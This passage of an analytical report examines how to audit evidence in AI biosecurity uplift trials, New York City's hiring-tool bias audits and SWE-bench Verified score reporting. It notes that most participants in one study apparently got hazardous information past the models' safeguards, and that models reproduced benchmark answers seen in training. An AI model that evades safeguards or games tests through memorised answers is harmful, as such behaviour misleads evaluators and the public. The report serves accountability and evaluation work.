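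I would treat the cell culture benefit as suggestive, although the team writes in the paper's discussion section that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". The AI group did succeed about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), which supports that claim. But the team tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and the simplest adjustment would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, below the observed P value. The tests were also one-sided, looking only for a benefit from AI, as the team had specified in advance.

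Eligibility checks matter more for this finding than for the primary one. If an auditor removed two successful people from the internet group as ineligible, the P value for all participants would fall from 0.059 to about 0.045.

### Funders on the advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The first two each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board. The funders advised on the design but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over it or over how the team ran the trial.

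But the board also authorized publication. The forum's members include companies whose models were in the trial, and a small effect would suit those companies. The paper's acknowledgments list staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon who helped with study design and operations, while its authors declare no competing interests.

Preregistration and blinding protect a trial from influence once it is under way, but they do less to protect its design. A funder could, for example, press for tasks so hard that hardly anyone succeeds with or without AI. The paper contains no sign that this happened, and the team had sized the trial to detect a large benefit. An auditor could check the board's minutes and earlier drafts of the protocol to see what the funders proposed and what the team accepted.

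### A computer-based study with thinner records

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in work done at a computer. The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio led the study. Participants had up to 13 hours for biology questions and programming tasks. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two accuracy figures is about 3.4.

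This does not contradict the Active Site trial, because answering questions about laboratory work differs from doing it. But the evidence about who took part is weaker.

The study defined novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments", set no maximum number of weeks of experience, and relied on self-reported backgrounds. Ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice questions. The appendix describes each person's background in one line, such as a degree in English or film, and none is obviously a biologist. The paper calls them the non-STEM group, though one was studying computer science and another was doing a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience.

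The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The appendix doesn't list their individual backgrounds, so a reader can't tell how many had studied biology.

Assignment was also less rigorous. The ten people alternated between working with and without AI, which lets researchers compare each person's results under both conditions. They picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet that stated their starting condition. The 47 programmers received a task and a condition at random, but the paper does not explain how the team randomized them.

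To its credit, the paper discloses several problems with the test conditions:

- The platform logged AI use, but the researchers could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most of the people on written tasks worked in person for hourly pay without performance bonuses, and so had little reason to cheat. Someone might still cheat to make a hard task less tedious.
- A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. The team stopped collecting data early for one benchmark and asked participants not to look up answers for the other.
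- Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and 11% of participants used it.
- The human participants' instructions for one task lacked a required part. The team graded their answers to that part on seven criteria, while it graded the AI models' answers on ten.

The paper also does not explain a discrepancy in its participant numbers. Its table on participants' behaviour is described as covering 57 people, but 98.5% of those working without AI are reported to have done independent research. No group of 57 or fewer can produce that percentage; the closest is 56 out of 57, or 98.2%. The table's percentages all fit a group of 68 without AI and a group of 77 with it. Even counting the ten people who worked under both conditions twice, the study had only 67 participants to divide between the two columns. Perhaps the table counts people once for each task or benchmark, but an auditor would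 need the underlying file to check.

This affects one of the study's main claims. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting hazardous information past the models' safeguards. That percentage matches 69 out of 77, so it may not be a share of people. According to the main text, these participants instead gave *no indication* of difficulty in their written comments, so the 89.6% would include anyone who struggled but didn't mention it.

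### Developers' own trials

AI developers also run uplift trials and use the results to decide how to release a model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift in tasks on acquiring biological weapons. The finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards.

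These trials usually test one model at a time. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies in general as extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants for example. Hong and colleagues write that hands-on laboratory studies are rare, and that existing ones, including one by Anthropic, either involve ten people or fewer or last only a short time. Neither group reports how Anthropic recruited its participants, whom it excluded or who graded their work. An auditor would need to get this information from Anthropic, which controls every step from recruitment to publication.

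In a small trial, each participant has a large effect on the result. In an invented trial with eight people in each group, graders score written plans out of 100. The AI group averages 60 and the internet group 35. One person in the AI group, who scored 95, turns out to be a trained virologist. Without that person, the AI group's average falls to 55 and the gap shrinks by a fifth. In a group of 77 with the same average, removing that person would lower the average by about half a point.

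Small trials are also quick to audit. If there are only sixteen files, an auditor could read all of them rather than a sample, and interview every participant, within a few days.

Grading is likely to be a harder problem. Researchers can't ask volunteers to acquire a real weapon, so they have to score something else, such as a written plan, which takes more judgement than reading an instrument. Removing names from the plans may not hide which group wrote them. In the computer-based study, responses written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, so an experienced grader could probably guess the group from the style. An auditor could ask graders to record their guesses, then check whether the guesses were better than chance.

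A developer has a reason to prefer a low uplift figure, because high uplift can oblige it to add costly safeguards or delay a release. Anthropic's finding for Claude Opus 4 went against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible, but we still can't tell from this whether the participants were novices.

### The records an auditor would need

Most of the missing evidence consists of ordinary files that a careful research team would already have:

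| To check | Active Site trial | Computer-based study | Developer's own trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | List of all applicants, with reasons for each rejection | Roster linking people to tasks and conditions, to explain the counts of 57, 68 and 77 | Recruiter's full list and payment records, including dropouts |
| Whether they were novices | Screening forms, transcripts and work histories for both groups | The same, especially for the 47 programmers | The same for every participant |
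| Assignment | Dated participant list in its original order, registered times and final group list | Spreadsheet's edit history and the method used for the programmers | Dated group list and the method behind it |
| Use of AI | Device and network logs, and confirmation that the models' safety classifiers were off | Platform logs and any browser records for people working without AI | Chat logs, the checkpoint used and its safeguard settings |
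| Scoring | Instrument files, including virus measurements for both thresholds | Submitted answers, answer keys and both versions of the grading criteria | Submitted work, grading criteria, each grader's marks and who employed them |
| Changes and exclusions | Attendance logs, committee decisions and dated ethics approvals | Dates and reasons for stopping a benchmark and adding a model | The plan as it stood before the trial, and the reason for each exclusion |

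Researchers can publish code and registration times, but transcripts identify people and chat logs may contain hazardous instructions, so an auditor would have to examine both in private. The research team also needs participants' permission to share them, which is much easier to get on the original consent form than by contacting 153 people a year later.

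## New York City's hiring law: whose data a bias audit uses

Active Site chose to publish as much as it did about its trial, but New York City makes some outside audits compulsory. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening job applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Audit laws for developers of the most capable AI models are newer, so the city's experience offers useful early evidence of how compulsory audits work in practice.

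The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people from different groups and compares the rates. The evaluation population is the set of applicants whose records the auditor uses, and the employer or the tool's vendor supplies those records.

### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify people, such as a program that sorts CVs. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A company that treats the score as one of three equal factors doesn't need an audit, and the company itself makes the initial judgement about how much weight the score carries.

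Covered employers must get a new audit every year, post a summary of it on the jobs section of their website, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Violations can cost up to $1,500 each per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But the law has no pass mark, and the city's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that it requires no particular action after a bad result, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

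The law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group. The rules disqualify anyone from auditing a tool if they helped to build, distribute or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors. In *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked for standards for auditors, but the final rules define only independence.

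### How missing applicants change the impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward in the hiring process. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and researchers apply the same threshold to the city's audits.

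Suppose a tool selects 200 of the 500 men and 150 of the 500 women it assesses. The women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. If the employer then removes 100 unselected women from the data as ineligible, the ratio rises to 0.94, although neither the tool nor its decisions have changed.

| Data in the audit | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.75 |
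| Without 100 unselected women | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.94 |
| Without 100 unselected women and 100 unselected men | 200 of 400 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.75 |

The employer may have had a proper reason to leave out the 100 records. The rules count someone as a candidate only if they applied for a specific job with the necessary information in the required format, so an employer could exclude unfinished applications. But it has to exclude them for men as well as women, just as a drug trial has to check eligibility in every group. If 100 of the unselected men had also sent unfinished applications, removing them would bring the ratio back to 0.75. An auditor who receives only 900 records, with no account of the other 100, can't tell that the employer applied its rule to only one sex.

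For tools that produce scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Leaving out low scorers distorts this measure in a second way, because it raises the median.

### Whose records the auditor may use

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use on applicants or employees. Test data means any other data, and employers can fall back on it if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The Rules of the City of New York give three examples:

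| Employer's history with the tool | Data its audit may use |
|---|---|
| Has never used it | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
| Six months of use, too little data on its own | Other employers' data if it adds its own six months, or test data |
| Three years of use, enough data | Its own data, or pooled data that includes its own, but not test data |

The department has set no threshold for statistical significance, so the auditor decides when there is too little real data. The department also has no requirements for the content of test data, although the summary must explain how the data was generated or obtained. An employer that never asks applicants their sex or race will have no usable historical data, however many people it screens. The official answers let such employers use test data, so an employer could avoid an audit of its real applicants by not asking for this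 information.

The official answers also say that auditors cannot use demographic data that software has inferred. An audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector shows how uncertain this rule is in practice. The auditing firm, BABL AI, disclosed in 2024 that HackerRank had sourced the dataset and that the sex and race labels were inferred because no self-declared data was available. It concluded that the dataset would probably count as test data. If that is right, a company can infer applicants' sex and race for an audit on test data but not for one on historical data.

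Pooling several employers' records can give a small employer a more reliable estimate, but it can also hide a disparity in that employer's own selections. Suppose one company assesses 100 men and 100 women and selects 50 men and 30 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. It adds these records to a pool from other employers, which selected half of their 2,400 men and half of their 2,400 women. The pooled ratio is 0.98, and the company can post that figure even if the other employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

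Employers can also limit the data to a particular period or region. The audit should explain why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law requires employers to disclose such choices but does not restrict them.

### Small groups and unknown applicants

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules include a worked example with 2,571 invented applicants. Of the 14 combinations of sex and race in the example, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.80, at 0.789. There are 17 of them, or 0.7% of the total, so an auditor could omit their ratio.

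There is a reasonable case for the omission, because one selection can noticeably change the ratio for such a small group. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for excluding a group, the number of applicants in it and their selection rate, which readers can use to work out the missing ratio.

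The ratios also exclude people whose sex or race is unknown. The summary must state how many there are, but not how many of them the tool selected. The worked example has 250 such people. If all of them were women the tool had rejected, the women's ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. The true figure would almost certainly be less extreme than this worst case, but a reader cannot narrow it down.

### Checking that the data are complete

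The posted summary must state the source of the data, explain the data, and give the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group. Readers can use these figures to check whether the tables agree with each other.

The city's own worked example fails this check. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, 204 of whom the tool selected. Its table by race and sex lists 395, with 172 selected. Leaving out 13 applicants of unknown sex could explain the lower total, but not 32 fewer selections. The group's ratio compared with white applicants is 0.97 on the first set of figures and 0.84 on the second. This is presumably a harmless drafting error in an invented example, but in a real audit it could mean that the two tables came from different versions of the file.

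If someone removed the same people from every table, however, the tables would still agree. Neither the rules on audits and data nor the official answers tell the auditor to confirm that the employer or vendor has supplied every record. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave the auditor, or a standards body, to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. An auditor who accepted whatever file arrived and got the arithmetic right would appear to meet the written requirements, though one could argue that such an evaluation isn't impartial.

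The check would often take little work. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the employer's system may have sent each of them an automatic acknowledgement. If the auditor picked 30 acknowledgements at random and looked for the names in the 900 supplied records, the chance of finding at least one person missing would be about 96%. Sampling only from the 900 records would not reveal the omission.

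If possible, the auditor should get the second list from someone other than whoever supplied the data. If the employer supplied it, the vendor's usage logs or bills may show how many people the tool assessed. If the vendor supplied pooled data, as in one of the rules' examples, the auditor can ask a few employers for their own counts.

### How few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers when the law was new. According to the summary in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The 96% can't be a share of the roughly 20 employers that posted audits, because no whole number of them gives that percentage, so some employers may have posted more than one.

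An employer without a posted audit isn't necessarily breaking the law, because it may not use such a tool or may give the tool's output too little weight for the law to apply. But an outsider can't tell that employer from one that ignores the law. The high ratios are also hard to interpret. The tools may treat groups similarly, employers with bad results may have chosen not to post them, or the data may have been incomplete.

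*Applied and Filtered* concludes that the audits fail to detect the disparities the law was meant to prevent. The 96% figure alone doesn't establish this, but the paper also reports its own audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of the people registered there and 49.8% of those hired, a statistically insignificant difference. But the ratio for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs was 0.786, and salary gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

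The comparison with New York is slightly unfair, because audits under the city's rules measure who moves forward after the tool's assessment, not only who is eventually hired. But the rules don't require separate ratios for different salary levels or kinds of job, so an audit could miss the same pattern.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

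The department found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise it lacked.

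One company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, so the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 came from lists of companies with posted audits, published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the sample excludes employers that had posted nothing and does not represent employers in general. Both reviews also relied on the published audits, which can't show whether a company withheld some of its applicants' records. The true number of problems could be higher or lower than 17.

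The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling should help with missing audits and notices, which candidates can see for themselves, but it won't help with incomplete data, because applicants can't tell whether an employer included theirs.

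### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The accepted changes include consulting the technology office, monitoring whether employers get their yearly audits, and asking for interviews, documents and demonstrations of the tools.

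The department declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the Comptroller's 17 cases, though it might look at some of them. Its claim about widespread non-compliance is hard to assess because the department has declined to do some of the work that would test it.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions a joint policy statement on AI enforcement from three city agencies.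 But the rules on audit data seem not to have changed. In August 2026, the department's page on the law still gave 5 July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin".

On 19 December 2025, New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise disparate impact expressly as a basis for employment discrimination claims. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that this adds to the risk of using a tool after data have shown such an effect. The amendment also gives employers more reason to want a high ratio, so auditors have more reason to check which records they received.

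### Whether a narrow rule is worth having

Critics objected from the start to the emphasis on ratios. One respondent, in the *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, warned of "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results" because the audit would ignore whether the scores were valid. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements, demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the areas needing attention. Their company, Eticas, has built a tool for these audits, so they have both practical experience and a commercial interest.

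The best defence of the law is that its rule is narrow enough for officials to enforce without settling what fairness means. They can check whether an employer has posted a table with the required groups, and anyone can recompute the ratios. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) credits the law with requiring details that fairness audits often omit, including the number of applicants whose demographic group is unknown and where the data came from. Broader audits would depend more on each auditor's judgement and be harder for a small agency to police.

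The Comptroller's findings partly support this defence. Staff from outside the department found at least 17 potential violations in audits that the department had largely passed, which suggests that compliance with the rule can be checked and that the department hadn't checked it properly. But a narrow rule works only if it covers the facts that determine the result, and this one omits the total number of people the tool assessed, which is the most important of them.

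The city could fix this without making the rule much broader. It could require each summary to explain any difference between the number of people the tool assessed and the number counted in the ratios, as trial reports do with a flow diagram. The auditor would check the number assessed against a record from someone other than whoever supplied the data. In the example above, the employer would have to account for the 100 missing women or make a false statement that an inspector could check against the vendor's logs.

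Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires notices to applicants and employees rather than bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The state's courts may still consider an employer's own anti-bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim. An employer that relies on such testing may have to show whose applications the tests included.

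## SWE-bench Verified: scores on fewer tasks than the benchmark has

AI developers also publish test scores that leave out some cases. When a benchmark is public, outsiders know how many cases it has and can work out how much the missing ones could have changed the score. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, became standard in announcements of new models. For much of 2025, OpenAI's scores covered only 477 of the tasks.

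### How the benchmark works

Each task is a real problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests that score it. Some tests failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

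The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included tasks with vague instructions and tests that could reject correct patches. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. It released those 500 in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

### Which tasks OpenAI left out, and why

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In the system card for o3-mini, OpenAI states that all its runs use "a fixed subset" of 477 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. OpenAI repeats this sentence in its announcements of o3 and o4-mini and of GPT-5.

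Two other announcements, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025), list the same 23 missing tasks. OpenAI published the list four months before it announced GPT-5, so it can't have picked the omissions to suit GPT-5's final results.

The stated reason for leaving out the 23 tasks varies slightly. In April it was that their solutions "could not run" on OpenAI's infrastructure. In August one note repeats this, while another says the solutions "did not reliably pass". Leaving out a task whose solution never runs is a simple decision, but if a known correct solution passes on only some attempts, someone has to decide how many failures justify leaving the task out. An auditor would ask for the logs of those attempts. They would also check that OpenAI had tested the benchmark's own reference solutions, because a rule based on a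 model's failures, unlike one based on reference solutions, can favour a particular model.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page published by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch describes leaving out some tasks as fairly common practice, and notes that later Anthropic releases corrected this by using all 500. OpenAI made the same correction in September 2025, when it released GPT-5-Codex.

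### How much the missing tasks could change a score

A model that solved a share p of the 477 tasks solved 477p tasks. Its score on the full 500-task benchmark would be 477p/500 if it failed all 23 missing tasks and (477p + 23)/500 if it solved them all.

OpenAI gave GPT-5's launch score as 74.9%, which is about 357 of the 477 tasks. The bounds are therefore

- lowest: 0.749 × 477 / 500 ≈ 71.5%
- highest: (0.749 × 477 + 23) / 500 ≈ 76.1%.

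The range is 4.6 percentage points wide whatever the score, because the 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark's 500. For Anthropic's 489 tasks, it would be 2.2 points wide. OpenAI itself published the lower bound for GPT-4.1, noting that 54.6% would become 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures. The GPT-5 announcement doesn't include this calculation.

A later figure suggests that GPT-5's true score was in the lower half of its range. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5 a score of 72.8%, apparently on all 500 tasks. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved about seven of the 23 missing tasks, or 29%, compared with 75% of the others. The missing tasks may have been unusually hard, but OpenAI may also have changed the test conditions, and scores vary between runs.

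Leaving out tasks doesn't always matter this much. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from its own runs, and calculated that the same exclusions would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the SWE-bench developers' leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The bounds matter most when two models are close. Suppose a rival scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks. That is below GPT-5's 74.9% but inside GPT-5's range, so the two scores don't show which model would solve more of the full benchmark. If 72.8% is the right figure for GPT-5, the rival is ahead. The ranking would be certain only if the rival had scored below 71.5% or above 76.1%.

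When two models skipped the same 23 tasks, their ranking on the full benchmark can reverse only if they are fewer than 23 tasks apart, or about 4.8 points on the 477 tasks that were run. GPT-5 led OpenAI's earlier model o3 by 5.8 points, or about 28 tasks, so it would still have been ahead even if o3 had solved all the missing tasks and GPT-5 none. But o3 led o4-mini by only one point, or about five tasks, so the missing tasks could have put o4-mini ahead.

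### Disclosed and undisclosed omissions

OpenAI disclosed that it left out some of the benchmark's tasks, so a reader who finds the footnote can calculate these bounds. Suppose a developer drops six more tasks because they crash during the final run, but still reports running 477. The range would then be 5.8 points wide, and readers could not tell. An auditor could find out by counting the distinct task names in the run logs.

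People who reuse a score tend to leave out that tasks were omitted, even when the developer disclosed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The first figure matches GPT-5's launch score, which excluded 23 tasks, but the article doesn't mention the exclusion. If the second figure covers all 500 tasks, the real improvement could be anywhere from about 5 to 9 points.

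### Changes in tools, settings and number of runs

Developers also changed the test conditions from one release to the next:

| Model | Tasks | Some of the reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 477 | A public harness called Agentless, five tries per task |
| o3-mini with tools | 477 | OpenAI's internal harness, four tries per task, a checkpoint that was not final |
| GPT-5 | 477 | High reasoning effort and an extra prompt |
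| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 500 | Extra-high reasoning effort |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Average of five runs, apparently without reasoning or the planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Average of 25 runs, with reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Average of five runs, with maximum reasoning effort |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Average of ten runs, with command line, file and submission tools |

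The harness can affect the score far more than the missing tasks do. In OpenAI's system card, o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with the internal tools. The checkpoints differed slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain the 22-point gap.

The ranking of two models can also reverse on the same tasks. With Agentless, o1 scored 48%, nine points more than o3-mini. In the GPT-4.1 announcement three months later, o3-mini scored 49.3% and o1 scored 41.0%. OpenAI notes there that scores depend heavily on prompts and tools, but it doesn't explain why the ranking reversed.

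The Agentless score also left out tries that produced no patch. For each task, OpenAI averaged only the remaining tries, and counted the task as a failure if there were none. For example, if two of a model's five tries produce no patch, two pass and one fails, OpenAI's method gives it 67% (two out of three), while counting every try gives 40%. OpenAI disclosed this rule too, but readers can't calculate its effect without knowing how many tries produced no patch.

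GPT-5's extra prompt told it to verify its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI reports that the same prompt didn't help o3, so it was reasonable to give each model the instructions that suited it. An auditor would still ask how many prompts OpenAI tried and whether it chose among them based on their results on the 477 scored tasks.

Increasing the number of runs from five to 25 makes the average score steadier but shouldn't raise or lower it. Suppose a model always solves 300 of the 500 tasks, never solves 100, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. Its expected score is 70%. A single run will typically differ from that by about one percentage point, an average of five runs by about 0.45 points, and an average of 25 by about 0.2.

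Choosing which runs to keep after seeing their scores biases the average. If the developer of this model made ten runs and reported only the best five, the model's reported score would rise by about 0.7 points on average. A developer might have a good reason to report only five of ten planned runs, such as a server failure that ruined the others, but an auditor would need to see that failure in the logs.

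### OpenAI's audit of the tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because many of the tasks were faulty. It had run o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that the model didn't consistently solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any fault they found.

They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 of them:

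- **Tests that were too narrow (49 tasks).** A correct patch could fail because it didn't match details that the instructions never mentioned. In one task, the tests called a function by a particular name, so a patch that used another name failed.
- **Tests that were too wide (26 tasks).** They checked for features that the instructions hadn't asked for. One task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.
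- **Other faults (7 tasks).**

OpenAI's summary attributes the problems in all 82 tasks to tests that reject correct solutions. The more detailed passage describes faults in the tests, the instructions or both. Only the first two groups, 75 tasks or 54%, clearly involve faulty tests.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, which o3 had not solved consistently. Tests that reject correct patches were most likely to be among these, because such tests make a model fail. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. The 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks. Few of those can have tests that reject most correct patches, since o3 passed them consistently. But some could have tests so lenient that a wrong patch passes, and an audit that starts from a model's failures would miss those tasks.

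OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instructions for certain tasks. This may explain why GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, GPT-5.2 drew on the project's release notes in its reasoning to identify a setting that the tests required but the instructions didn't.

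Scores have since risen well above what the faulty tests would seem to allow. If nobody could solve the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Steel.dev, which compiles a leaderboard, lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model with that score fails 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have learned those answers in training or guessed what the tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

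OpenAI was an unusual auditor because it had helped to create the benchmark, competed on it, and used its own model to select the tasks for review. A developer could benefit from discrediting a test on which its rivals do well. But OpenAI was also criticising its own earlier work, and anyone can check the examples it published. The article doesn't list the verdicts for all 138 tasks or define "consistently", so outsiders can't repeat the selection or check most of the judgements.

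### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI gives the results as shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February, so the two audits are easy to compare wrongly:

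| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Judged faulty | Share of reviewed tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 286 of 731 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

The engineers decided independently at first, but they could then consult the automated analysis, which may have influenced some of them. OpenAI doesn't mention giving them any unflagged tasks, so it's unclear how many faults the filter missed among the other 445 tasks, or how often these engineers would call an ordinary task broken. OpenAI could have mixed in 60 unflagged tasks chosen at random, without telling the engineers which ones they were. If the engineers had found no faults in those 60, the share of faulty tasks among the unflagged ones would probably be below 5%.

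OpenAI didn't recommend another replacement. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding agent index in mid-June.

### Standard runs by third parties

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, on 484 of the 500 tasks. It leaves out the other 16 because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests need network access. By default, all models get the same simple harness, similar tools and a generous limit on the amount of text they can process. Epoch blocks network access and deletes the later history of each project's code so that models can't look up the human-written fix.

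These runs make models easier to compare, but they don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic carried out its own test as described. Epoch upgraded its harness in February 2026 and scores rose significantly, so its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't comparable. Its main chart now shows only results from the new version. Epoch now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

Others also test models under the same conditions. SWE-bench's developers publish a comparison in which every model uses only a command line, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the safety research organisation CAIS, describes a similar approach. But these scores generally come out after a model's release, when the developer's own figure has already spread.

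Under one proposal, third parties would also produce the benchmark scores published at a model's launch. The developer would give an independent organisation access to the model at least a week before release and tell it which benchmarks to run. The organisation would use a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch, whatever they were. Developers, governments and donors could fund it, provided that it could survive losing any one funder and that no developer had a seat on its board. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on common settings and publish a joint report that also covers their older models.

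The main objection to a standard harness is that models work best in their own. Developers train them to use particular tools, and customers often use those same tools, so a standard harness could understate what a model can do in practice. Anthropic has pointed out that SWE-bench Verified measures an "agent", meaning the model together with its harness. The 22-point gap between o3-mini's two scores supports this, and harnesses also make a large difference on other benchmarks, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3.

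Under the proposal, the independent organisation would run both harnesses and publish both scores. This costs more, but it would let readers see how much of a model's lead comes from its tools. The organisation would probably still have to leave out some tasks that wouldn't run, as Epoch does. But if it left out the same tasks for every developer, two models could change places on the full benchmark only if they were separated by fewer tasks than it had omitted.

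## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: tests held and run by their owners

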